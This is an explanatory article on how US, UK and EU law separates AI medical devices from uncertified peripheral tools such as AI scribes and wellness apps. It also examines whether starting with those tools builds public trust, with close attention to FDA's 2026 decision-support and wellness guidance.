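# Starting medical AI outside device certification: the legal boundary and the effect on public trust

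## What are peripheral uses of AI in healthcare, and what does full certification involve?

Hospitals, clinics and patients use artificial intelligence (AI) for medical tasks, such as looking for tumours on a scan, estimating a patient's risk of sepsis or suggesting a treatment. They also use it for peripheral tasks, such as writing up consultations, booking appointments or preparing bills. A diagnostic system must usually go through an outside review before its maker can sell it, but a note-taking tool usually does not need one. One proposal for bringing AI into healthcare is to begin with the uses that need no such review, so that good experience with them prepares the public for AI in diagnosis and treatment.

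The proposal combines a legal claim that these uses fall outside full certification with a claim that experience with them affects trust in other systems. Either claim could be true without the other, and both use terms that have narrower meanings in law or research than in conversation.

### Peripheral uses

A peripheral use of AI supports administration, documentation or general wellness and has no diagnostic or therapeutic purpose. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) also uses the word "peripheral" for the bureaucratic tasks that keep physicians from their core work.

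The best-known example is the ambient scribe, called "ambient voice technology" in British documents, which records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Abridge, the scribe that Aslim and colleagues studied, first uses speech recognition to transcribe the recording word for word. A language model of the kind that powers chatbots then picks out the clinically relevant parts and arranges them under the usual headings of a medical note, also drawing on the patient's earlier notes and existing diagnoses. The physician checks the draft, against the transcript if necessary, corrects it and signs it into the record.

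*Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), mentions several tools closely related to the scribe. Coding software matches terms from the conversation, such as the name of a condition, to standard clinical codes. Drafting software prepares discharge summaries and letters from the transcript and the patient's record. Similar tools draft replies to patients' messages, fill appointment slots or assemble the paperwork for an insurer's approval.

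Wellness apps, which encourage exercise or better sleep without reference to any disease, are also peripheral. In MHRA's examples of administrative software, a clinician reviews the output before anyone uses it, but wellness apps give their output directly to the user without that safety check.

### Purpose, not technology

A medical device is a product, including software, with a medical purpose. The purposes listed in British regulations include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease, similar purposes for injuries, and investigating or modifying the anatomy or a physiological process. The American definition is similar, covering products that their makers intend to be used to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease.

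Whether a product counts as a medical device therefore depends on its intended purpose, which is what the maker says or implies it is for. Under British rules, the evidence is the labelling, instructions and promotional material. The American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls this "intended use". According to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for an advisory committee, a product's design and the circumstances of its distribution can also be evidence of what its maker intends.

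Whether a product is a medical device depends on the purpose its maker claims for it, rather than on its technology or where people use it. MHRA gives the example of two scribes with identical functions, both of which summarise a consultation for the clinician to review. A scribe sold as a documentation aid is not a device. It becomes one if the maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes", and a disclaimer elsewhere on the website does not change that. FDA applies similar reasoning to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. A foundation model generally has no medical purpose, but a company that builds one into a product for diagnosing disease has made a device.

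This arrangement has a weakness with generative AI, because a model can produce output that its maker never intended. FDA points out that a tool for summarising consultations might invent a diagnosis that nobody had raised. MHRA does not think that an unintended output by itself gives a product a new purpose, but it expects makers to design against such errors. A product's legal status is therefore a better guide to what the maker is selling than to what might go wrong.

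### Full certification

Full certification means outside review before sale. How much review a device needs depends largely on its risk class. The United States has three classes, from Class I (lowest risk) to Class III (highest). Britain and the European Union (EU) split the middle class in two, making four: I, IIa, IIb and III. A product can move between classes if its purpose changes, because the purpose affects the risk.

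In the United States, FDA reviews medical devices, and most makers who need a review use the 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* explains that the maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market, known as the predicate. The maker therefore does not have to prove the device's worth from nothing. If no predicate exists but the risk is low to moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request, which asks FDA to classify a new type of device. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)* reports 4,151 510(k) submissions and 69 De Novo requests in the 2025 fiscal year.

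The fees below come from FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply from October 2026. The times come from FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) and cover fiscal year 2025 submissions for all types of device, not only software.

| Route | When it applies | Standard fee (small firms) | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Low to moderate risk, predicate exists | $28,653 ($7,163) | 141 days on average |
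| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, no predicate | $191,020 ($47,755) | 278 days on average |
| Premarket approval | High risk | $636,732 ($159,183) | FDA's goal is 180 days of its own time, or 320 with an advisory panel |

Makers account for about half of the time on the 510(k) and De Novo routes, which they spend answering FDA's questions or gathering more data while the review clock is paused. A fifth of the 510(k) decisions came within 60 days, and another fifth took 237 days or more. The De Novo average is provisional because 12 of the 62 requests that FDA had accepted were still waiting for a decision at the end of June 2026. Of the 50 closed by then, FDA had granted 28 and declined or deleted most of the others, and makers had withdrawn the rest. By contrast, FDA found equivalence in about 96% of the 510(k) submissions on which it ruled.

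In Britain and the EU, independent organisations designated by government do this review instead of the regulator. They are called approved bodies in Britain and notified bodies in the EU. They audit the maker's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product, and assess the technical file that documents the device. *Fees for Certification Service Activities* (2025), the price list of the Irish notified body NSAI, puts the assessment of a technical file at between €19,500 and €75,000, with audits costing a further €3,000 per auditor per day.

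European certification has also been slow. The European Commission's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices* covers the work of 51 notified bodies up to February 2025. For certificates that cover both the quality system and the product, 60% of the bodies reported an average time of 13 to 18 months and 29% reported 19 to 24 months, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. Here too the maker accounts for more than half of the time. In May 2026 the Commission adopted uniform procedures for notified bodies in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977*. The consultancy page I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update* lists the new maximum times as 30 days for the application and contract, 120 for the audit, 90 for the technical file and 20 for the certificate. The total of 260 days is well below the times the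 bodies reported, though certification could presumably still take longer if the maker is slow with documents.

These fees exclude the cost of producing the evidence, which may be larger. Official figures for that cost are hard to find. An industry guide, MedDeviceGuide's *How Much Does CE Marking Cost for Medical Devices?*, estimates a total of €32,000 to €110,000 for a class IIa device in the EU, including testing, documentation and the notified body's fees, but this is only a rough indication. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Survey results of the 19th NB survey (MDR/IVDR)* (2026) shows that, where notified bodies knew the size of their clients, 90% were small or medium-sized enterprises. For a company with one product and little revenue, a year's wait may do more harm than the expense.

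### Three ways to avoid it

People often call any AI product without full certification "unregulated". That word covers three quite different legal positions.

A peripheral AI product may not legally be a medical device. American law expressly excludes certain software for the administrative support of a health care facility, and certain software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. In the UK, the MHRA also treats a tool that only transcribes or summarizes as a non-device. Device law does not apply to such products, so much of the checking is left to the buyer. The MHRA tells healthcare users of these tools to consider carefully what information they need to use them safely.

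Under enforcement discretion, by contrast, the product is a device and the rules apply, but the regulator has announced that it will not enforce them. FDA does this for some products it considers low-risk, and suggests it might do so for generative AI that produces health reminders or tracking tools for patients with chronic diseases. It says it does not intend to enforce the requirements "at this time". A maker relying on this policy has less protection than one whose product the statute excludes, because the agency can withdraw the policy.

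The remaining possibility is that the product is a device in the lowest class. In the EU, the maker of an ordinary Class I device declares that the device complies with the law, without needing a notified body. The exceptions, such as sterile devices and those with a measuring function, have little to do with software. Britain likewise requires an approved body only for class IIa and above. In the US, about 74% of Class I devices need no 510(k), according to FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*. The maker still has legal duties. FDA's *Device Classification Panels* lists registration, labelling and good manufacturing practice among the controls that still apply to exempt devices.

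An AI scribe outside the legal definition of a medical device and a self-declared Class I app both reach patients without outside review, but only the app's maker has made any commitment to a regulator. That difference could matter if certification turns out to build public trust, even though few patients would know which group a given product belongs to.

### Trust, acceptance and reliance

Trust is the belief that an AI system, or the people who run it, will perform well and act in one's interest. It differs from acceptance, which is the willingness to have an AI system used in one's care, and from reliance, which is acting on what the system produces, often without checking it.

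In a clinic, these can easily occur separately. A patient with no opinion of the software may agree to an AI scribe because refusing the doctor felt awkward, or because the doctor will read the note anyway. Another may believe the software is accurate and still not want a conversation about drinking recorded. A tired physician may sign drafts unread while doubting their quality. A survey question about comfort with AI note-taking therefore measures acceptance of note-taking. It does not show whether people believe the notes will be right, still less what they would do if an AI system recommended an operation.

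Researchers, too, can treat use of a tool as evidence of trust in it. Aslim and colleagues had unusually detailed records from a large American health network, where nearly all eligible physicians had tried the AI scribe within fourteen months. In their summary figures, physicians kept the AI-generated note in 29% of sessions, and those who accepted AI text left on average 83% of it unchanged. Aslim and colleagues interpret the 83% as suggesting "a high degree of trust in the tool among active users". That may be right, but physicians who distrusted the tool, checked every line and found few mistakes would also leave most of the text unchanged, as would physicians who had no time to read it. One could argue the opposite from the 29%. The physicians could also rate notes out of five stars, which comes closer to recording their opinion, though only of a note's quality.

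Those figures describe physicians, who can compare a draft with a conversation they took part in, but the proposal depends on patients. Patients usually have no draft to correct, so their reliance would show in whether they follow an AI system's advice or ask for a second opinion.

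## Why do some people propose starting with peripheral uses?

The case for starting with peripheral uses has five premises, though few of its supporters state them all:

1. Mistakes in peripheral tasks do less harm than mistakes in diagnosis or treatment, and someone can usually correct them in time.
2. Peripheral tools need no full certification, so they reach hospitals sooner and at lower cost.
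3. Their benefits show quickly.
4. Hospitals that use them learn how to buy, monitor and govern AI.
5. Patients and clinicians who get used to AI in these tasks will accept more of it elsewhere.

Only the claim about certification is a legal one, and the law determines only whether a tool needs outside review. How much time and money a maker saves by skipping that review is an empirical question. The other claims on the list are also empirical.

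The conclusion about trust depends on the last premise. If the other four were true and that one false, a hospital would still have good reasons to buy an AI scribe, but no reason to expect its patients to be more ready to accept an AI diagnosis. The experience hospitals gain is a separate benefit. A hospital that had learned from using AI scribes might run a diagnostic system better, and so deserve more trust, without its patients noticing.

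### From paperwork to a "reservoir of trust"

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the physician Robert Wachter made an early version of the argument in *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Deliver on Its Promise in Health Care?* (2023). They were mainly interested in productivity. Technologies such as electricity and computers took decades to make work more efficient, because organisations first had to change how they worked. Brynjolfsson and Wachter thought that healthcare might get through this stage with generative AI in five to ten years. They expected the "early wins" in writing notes, scheduling appointments, and sending bills and requests for insurers' approval. They wrote that experience with these tasks "will likely pave the way" for uses that affect patients more directly (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).

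That passage is about organisations' experience and does not mention patients' trust. Applied Clinical Trials (2023) reported that the two also asked regulators for standards that "facilitate trust in genAI", so they did not want to avoid regulation.

Wachter added a historical reason in an interview, Colliver's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Transform Health Care* (2023). He said medical AI failed from the 1960s to the 1980s partly because the systems were poor, but mostly because developers started with the hardest problem, replacing the doctor as diagnostician. The technical part of this argument has since weakened. In *Will GPT-4 be the technology that finally transforms healthcare for the better?* (2023), Wachter compared the clinical reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-4 to that of a very good medical resident. By early 2026, in Smith's *AI and Healthcare*, a podcast on geriatrics, he was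 describing studies in which AI alone did better than doctors working with AI. The case for starting small now depends more on the consequences of an error, including the public reaction, than on what the technology can do.

Wachter emphasized trust when he discussed his book *A Giant Leap* in 2026. On a physicians' podcast, KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), he said his greatest fear is a widely reported case in which AI kills a patient and the backlash sets the field back five years. Doctors and nurses who feared for their jobs could use such a case against the technology. He therefore thinks it was smart to begin with "small-bore problems" such as notes and chart summaries, which built up "a reservoir of trust". He told Tradeoffs, a health policy podcast, that scribes are "a proof of principle", and compared them to a single in baseball rather than a home run.

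This is a slightly different claim from the last premise on the list. Here, trust only has to stop people from giving up on medical AI after a death, even if it doesn't make anyone want an AI diagnosis. Wachter also says more about doctors' trust than about patients'. His main evidence is that scribes are so popular with physicians that some might threaten to leave if UCSF switched the scribes off. His main point about patients is that they notice the doctor looking at them again.

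*Generative AI in health care* (2024), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, recommends low-risk uses partly because they let patients "gradually comprehend the AI's capabilities and establish trust in its utility", and let developers test their systems before moving to higher-risk ones. It adds that patients "already accustomed to AI applications in various settings" may find it easier to trust similar technology in healthcare. The "various settings" appear to include life outside medicine, and the healthcare use under discussion is collecting a patient's history, so the sentence is weaker support for moving from scribes to diagnosis than people sometimes take it to be. The commentary also says that patients' trust is still too low for AI to be widely used in treatment.

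Some clinicians have reached a similar view on their own. Jørgensen, Merrild and colleagues interviewed 12 family doctors in 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, for *The Perceptions of Potential Prerequisites for Artificial Intelligence in Danish General Practice* (2025). The doctors wanted AI to begin with "low-hanging fruit", such as handling test results or scheduling annual check-ups, so that early successes could give them confidence in it. The researchers chose doctors who were interested in new technology, so others may be harder to convince.

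The Danish doctors also wanted these first tasks to affect their relationship with patients as little as possible. That is sensible, but it complicates the argument about public trust, because patients never see many of the safest tasks, such as assigning billing codes, and so can't get used to AI through them. If familiarity produces trust, nearly all of that trust has to come from patients' experience with scribes, automated replies and booking agents.

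The premise about institutional learning has more practical backing. Digital Health Canada's *Where to Start with Clinical AI in Healthcare* (2026) advises organisations to begin with one or two tools that support existing work, track a few simple measures such as hours saved, user satisfaction and safety concerns, and evaluate more thoroughly where the clinical risk is higher. Wachter says that UCSF now vets new tools far more rigorously than it did ten years ago. But measuring the hours that a scribe saves does little to prepare an organisation to measure how many cancers a diagnostic system misses. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of a summit held by the medical journal JAMA, cites the former FDA commissioner Robert Califf, who did not believe that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.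 American hospitals were by then buying administrative AI rapidly.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

Wachter's favourite model for building trust is Waymo, whose driverless taxis he takes about once a week, sometimes napping on the way. By his account, the industry started with cruise control and automatic braking, then had cars drive millions of miles with a human watching before anyone removed the driver. His cautionary example is Cruise, a rival service owned by General Motors. One of its cars ran over a woman and nearly killed her, and he says the company was out of business within a year.

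The comparison with self-driving cars combines two different kinds of step. Cruise control is an easier task than driving, and its success did not show that a computer could turn left across rush-hour traffic. Supervised driving did, because the car was performing the same task it would later perform alone. An AI scribe is more like cruise control. It may make doctors and patients comfortable with AI, but a million accurate notes would not show that an AI system can recognise a pulmonary embolism. The medical equivalent of supervised driving would be a diagnostic system supervised by a doctor while someone counted its errors, and such a system would usually be a medical device. The more convincing part of the comparison therefore supports supervised clinical use.

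Cruise is also an awkward example because Waymo operated in the same city and kept growing. Caliri and Kennedy's *A Vision for Healthcare AI in America* puts Waymo's share of San Francisco's rideshare trips at more than 27%. The accident appears to have ruined Cruise without ruining driverless taxis. Wachter could plausibly reply that Waymo's careful record protected it. But in that case trust depends on each company's record, and one company's good scribe might do little for trust in another company's diagnostic system.

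### The cost of waiting

Critics of a slow start argue that the largest health gains lie in diagnosis and access to care, so years spent on paperwork lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Wachter accepts much of this argument. He wrote in 2023 that AI would have to "reshape clinical care" to be truly transformative. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on a Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) discusses his January 2026 New York Times essay, "Stop worrying and let AI help save your life".

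Venture investors put the objection most forcefully. Khosla Ventures' *The Opportunity for AI in Healthcare is here now!* argues that excessive caution already harms patients, "by omission instead of commission". The same essay advertises the chance to build a trillion-dollar company. Caliri and Kennedy work at 8VC, another venture firm, and want a direct route for clinical AI. They divide healthcare AI into four levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars:

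| Level | What the AI does | Main changes proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0: administrative | Schedules appointments, drafts notes and does other back-office work | None |
| 1: assistive | Coaches patients and answers questions, but does not diagnose or prescribe | Insurance payment; a federal standard to replace differing state rules |
| 2: supervised autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes while a clinician monitors all or some decisions | FDA reform; state licences for AI; temporary billing codes |
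| 3: autonomous | Does the same without a supervising clinician | Broader state licences; direct payment by Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans |

Caliri and Kennedy accept that administrative AI creates "real value", and report that it already earns more than $1 billion a year. But they do not think it can fix the cost of American healthcare. They think the higher levels could, but say these are "currently banned de facto or de jure".

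Some medical AI is already allowed, so "banned" is too strong. According to Angus and colleagues, FDA has cleared more than 1,200 AI tools as medical devices, most of them for imaging, and Caliri and Kennedy themselves name companies that already offer AI health coaches. The obstacles they describe in detail mostly concern money and licensing. Insurers rarely pay for such services, and state laws on medical practice would probably stop an AI system from prescribing on its own.

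Their best example is diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Only about half of eligible Medicare patients are screened for it. The FDA still required one AI screening tool to catch at least 85% of cases, although the figures that Caliri and Kennedy cite put ophthalmologists at 33% to 77%. They conclude that regulators should compare AI with the care people actually receive, which for many is none. Their firm has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and they say openly that each level must be "investable". This is a reason to check their figures, but not to dismiss the problem of unscreened patients.

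A hospital can use AI scribes while the maker of a diagnostic system applies to FDA, so starting with peripheral uses delays clinical AI only if it diverts money or attention from clinical AI, or if policymakers treat it as a reason to wait. Wachter replies that haste could cause a longer delay than caution, because a death could provoke a backlash. If a fatal error did set clinical AI back five years, some caution at the start would cause little delay by comparison, but the five-year figure is a guess.

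The two sides are also closer than their language suggests, because the investors want to move in steps too. Caliri and Kennedy would open one level at a time and "accelerate or apply the brakes" depending on the results. Khosla Ventures would let AI practise medicine only after it had outperformed the median physician and won FDA approval. The system would then work as an "AI intern" under full supervision for five to seven years, and under a physician's licence for another decade. But the investors reject the idea that the steps that earn trust should be administrative.

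### Who benefits from easy entry

Another objection is that easy entry favours whatever pays hospitals, which may not be what helps patients. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) argues that buyers have put financial benefits ahead of clinical ones because there is no suitable way to pay for health AI. Where no regulator reviews a tool, its adoption depends on market forces. An AI scribe brings in no revenue directly, so hospitals justify its cost by lower burnout, extra appointments or fuller documentation for billing. Some makers of coding software receive a share of the additional revenue it generates, which gives them a reason to exaggerate how ill patients are. Cheatham worked for the venture firm Bessemer Venture Partners, so this criticism does not come only from opponents of the industry.

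Hospital purchases partly fit this pattern. ASTP's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025), a US government brief, found that billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses of predictive AI. Billing use rose by 25 percentage points within a year and scheduling by 16, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*. But the most common use was still predicting which inpatients would deteriorate, so many hospitals already had clinical predictive tools before they adopted administrative ones.

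In the National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI*, the medical AI researcher H. Estiri complains that investment has concentrated on administrative efficiency while avoiding the harder problems of outcomes, equity and access. Wachter concedes part of the point. He told Tradeoffs that if an AI scribe saves a few minutes a day, his hospital will probably keep the gain, perhaps by adding a patient to each doctor's schedule, and bills may not fall.

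Certification would not remove this problem. Jain and colleagues cite a study of more than 500 FDA-cleared devices, only two of which had generated over 10,000 paid insurance claims in four years. A clinical tool can pass its review and still go unused because nobody pays for it. But the objection does matter for trust, because patients who know AI mainly as something that raises their bills or turns down their claims may like it less for being familiar with it.

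### Low risk and light regulation

Wachter and Brookings want to start with tasks in which an error does little damage. Certification depends on a tool's intended purpose rather than its risk, so two identical AI scribes can carry the same risk but differ in legal status.

The more worrying mismatch occurs when a tool needs no review but can still do serious harm. Angus and colleagues give the example of software that schedules operating rooms. It makes no diagnoses and no one has to evaluate it, but it can change how long patients wait for urgent surgery. If they waited longer, the hospital might never connect the delay with the software. Insurers' use of AI to judge requests for treatment is similar. Many American physicians believe that it harms patients, but Angus and colleagues knew of no study that had examined its effect on denial rates. Wachter worries most about general chatbots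 that patients consult on their own, which he describes as wholly unregulated. When he reviewed 12 such exchanges for the Washington Post, some answers were excellent and others dangerous, including one that encouraged a patient to try the antiparasitic drug ivermectin for testicular cancer.

A hospital that picks its first AI tools because they need no approval could therefore end up with some risky ones. To choose by risk, it would have to ask what happens when the tool is wrong and who would notice. With a scribe, the doctor is usually expected to notice errors when reading the draft. Yet Wachter himself says, in Smith's podcast, that people are "very bad at perpetual vigilance" over technology they have learned to trust. If he is right, doctors will read the drafts less carefully as they come to trust the scribe, which will weaken the check that makes it a safe place to start.

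## Where does United States law draw the line?

The American definition of a medical device is broad enough to cover a great deal of software. Congress narrowed it in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The first part of that section, 520(o)(1), lists five kinds of software function that are not devices. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, set them out by letter:

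| Exclusion | What the software is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (A) | Administrative support of a health care facility | Billing or scheduling |
| (B) | Encouraging a healthy lifestyle, with no relation to disease | An app that plays relaxing music |
| (C) | Electronic patient records | A hospital's record system |
| (D) | Transferring, storing, converting or displaying data and results | Software that sends test results to a clinic |
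| (E) | Clinical decision support | A warning that two drugs interact |

AI scribes do not appear on the list by name, but a scribe sold only for documentation arguably needs no exclusion. If it starts to suggest diagnoses, only the last exclusion, which has the strictest conditions, is likely to cover it.

The exclusions apply to functions rather than whole products, so when a product has both excluded and regulated functions, FDA assesses the regulated ones. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026) warns that a product that is not a device at first can become one when its maker adds features that predict risk or suggest a diagnosis. It also describes companies that sell nearly identical software for passing patients' home readings to clinicians but disagree about whether it is a device. Each company decides for itself, and may learn that it was wrong only when FDA objects.

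The government can bring even a function excluded by statute back under device law if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely. It must first give notice and take comments, which makes this harder than withdrawing enforcement discretion. The Cures Act also requires FDA to report every two years on the risks and benefits of excluded software. In July 2026, the agency asked for evidence for its next report, including on alert fatigue and overreliance. These reports may reveal a problem with a whole category of software, but they do not involve testing individual products before sale.

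### The four criteria for decision support

Clinical decision support escapes the definition of a device only if it meets all four of the criteria in 520(o)(1)(E). FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. In outline, they are:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
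2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or makes recommendations to one, on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The first two criteria concern the data the software may use. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Software may use a radiologist's written report, but not the scan. FDA also expects "well-understood and accepted sources" to support the relevance of patient information.

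Under the third criterion, software may offer a list of options, ranked or unranked, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". A reminder about breast cancer screening and a ranked list of glaucoma treatments both meet the criterion, but a sepsis alarm does not.

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the maker explain the software's purpose and inputs, how the maker developed and tested the algorithm, and what information about the patient is missing. FDA gives two examples of tools that search a database of clinical studies and rank drugs or other treatments for a particular patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer tool shows the doctor the full studies and identifies those that best match the patient, and FDA does not consider it a device. The depression tool does neither, so FDA considers it a device.

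FDA does not think that software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its suggestions independently. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. Wachter has a similar worry about vigilance. But software can meet the criterion by making independent review possible, without anyone having to show that busy doctors actually do it.

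Advice to patients cannot meet the third criterion, however accurate or well explained it is, because the exclusion covers only recommendations to health care professionals. FDA defines a health care professional as someone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide care. The fourth criterion also depends on a professional's review. Congress seems to have been willing to remove FDA's review only where a trained person could assess the software's advice before it was acted on. FDA gives the example of an app that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes. The app fails the third criterion because its user is a patient, and the fourth because the decision is urgent.

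An app for patients may still avoid review in other ways, such as through the lifestyle exclusion or enforcement discretion.

### Decision support after January 2026

FDA revised its guidance on decision support and wellness products on 6 January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), a commentary on the FDA Law Blog, compares the new decision support guidance with the 2022 version. In 2022, FDA said that software was a device if it offered "a single, specific, selected output" or gave a risk score for a specific disease. FDA removed both statements from the new version.

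FDA still considers such software a device because it fails the third criterion. But FDA "intends to exercise enforcement discretion" "if only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic, drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, or estimates the risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant. In each case, a professional is supposed to consider the result before acting on it.

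Since January 2026, the AI tools that need no outside review have included some for plainly clinical uses such as these, provided that they stay within FDA's conditions. A hospital that buys only tools without full certification may therefore be starting with clinical work rather than paperwork.

Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear why FDA did not interpret the third criterion more generously. The immediate result for developers would have been the same, but discretion lets FDA reverse the policy later. The wording is also odd when applied to risk scores, because an antibiotic may be the only appropriate option for a patient, but a 12% risk of a heart attack is not an option. Makers of risk scores will probably learn more from FDA's examples than from the rule.

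### One risk score in three versions

FDA works through one such example in the guidance, and Faruq and Deoras identify the criteria that each version fails.

The basic version predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events for a clinician to consider. It uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and level of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. These are separate pieces of ordinary medical information, so the software meets the first two criteria. Because the decision is not urgent, it can also meet the fourth if the maker explains the software well enough. It fails the third because it gives a specific output, but FDA is prepared to overlook that failure alone, so the maker can sell the score without review.

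A second version adds data on genetic variants. It fails the first criterion because FDA treats genetic sequences and variants as patterns, and it fails the second because the variants' relevance to the prediction is not established. FDA exercises discretion only for software that otherwise meets the criteria, so this version needs review.

The third version uses the same inputs as the basic version but predicts whether the patient will have a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. A clinician who receives a high score may have to act at once, without time to examine the reasoning behind it. The software therefore fails the fourth criterion and needs review.

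| Version | Criteria that rule out an exemption or discretion | Legal position | FDA review before sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future risk, ordinary data | None beyond the third, which FDA overlooks | Device under enforcement discretion | No |
| Future risk, unestablished genetic data added | First and second | Device under FDA oversight | Yes |
| Risk in the next 24 hours, ordinary data | Fourth | Device under FDA oversight | Yes |

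Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA does not say how far ahead a prediction must look to qualify. The other examples give little further guidance. FDA accepts the 90-day estimate for lung transplants, but not software that uses daily readings to predict whether a heart failure patient will need hospital care, because it regards that decision as time-critical. A company whose score covers the next two weeks would have to guess whether it qualifies or ask the agency.

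Small design changes can also alter the result. If the maker offered the basic score to patients, this policy would no longer protect it, because the user would not be a professional. If the software instead gave the clinician a list of suitable cholesterol-lowering drugs, it could meet all four criteria and fall outside the definition of a device, so the maker would no longer depend on FDA's discretion.

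The score's accuracy does not affect any of these outcomes. The FDA recommends that makers describe their validation studies to clinicians, but no outside reviewer checks the basic version before sale. A badly validated score that uses ordinary inputs could reach patients sooner than a good one that uses new genetic data.

### Wellness products and blood pressure

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) uses enforcement discretion to give other low-risk wellness products much the same freedom that the lifestyle exclusion gives software. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) separates the two groups. The law excludes an app that encourages exercise for general fitness. If the app's maker adds that exercise may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure, the app depends on FDA's discretion instead. Any physical wellness product, such as a watch, also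 depends on that discretion.

FDA "does not intend to examine" low-risk wellness products even to determine whether they are devices. It also does not intend to enforce the rules that apply after sale, including those on manufacturing quality and on reporting injuries and malfunctions. FDA may therefore be less likely to learn of a fault in one of these products than of a fault in an ordinary device.

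The largest change in January concerned sensors. In 2025, FDA had sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a wearable that estimates blood pressure. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, the agency argued that blood pressure was "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the product could not be for wellness alone. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices* quotes a September 2025 safety communication in which FDA said that blood pressure devices "are not low risk". In January 2026, FDA's examples of acceptable wellness products included a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure.

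Such a product must still be non-invasive, make no claim to diagnose or treat disease, not replace an authorised medical device and not guide clinical action. If its values resemble those that clinicians use, the maker must validate them, but FDA accepts the maker's own testing as one method. A glucose monitor with tiny needles would not qualify even if its maker sold it only for nutrition, because it pierces the skin.

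The wristband may tell its wearer that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, since the product can advise them to seek help without telling them why. They also find the guidance inconsistent because a product may show validated clinical values but may not use clinical thresholds. FDA does not explain where makers should find a separate "wellness" range.

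Calling these products "approved" is inaccurate. FDA cautions that a product's coverage by its policy "does not establish that it has been shown to be safe and/or effective". A buyer who sees a blood pressure reading on a well-known brand of watch might easily assume otherwise.

The Congressional Research Service adds that FDA's new policy does not specifically address AI. The policy leaves the status of wellness chatbots and AI analysis of wearable data uncertain. FDA also plans to use discretion in TEMPO, a pilot for digital health devices.

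### Innovation and safety

Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said in a video that the two revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 guidance, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, had also argued that FDA held back useful software by adding conditions with no clear basis in the statute. Covington thinks FDA has softened its position on single recommendations but kept its overall approach.

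Gonzalez and Newberger see a broader push towards deregulation, and ask whether FDA has "to some extent, prioritized innovation over patient safety". They agree that the agency was sometimes too cautious about low-risk software. They worry more about software that gives risk scores or likely diagnoses, which could harm patients if its maker has not validated it properly. They also call it unusual that FDA made such substantial changes without seeking public comment. Their blog invites companies to ask for advice on the new rules, so they are unlikely to be hostile to industry.

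The criticism seems stronger for some changes than for others. A clinician can compare a five-year risk score with the patient's history, but someone who gets a falsely reassuring blood pressure reading at home may have nothing to compare it with and may put off seeing a doctor. FDA's requirement to validate the reading addresses this danger, but under a policy of not examining such products, the agency will often have to rely on the maker's claim that the reading was validated. FDA did not estimate in either guidance how many useful products the old rules had delayed or how many unsafe ones they had stopped.

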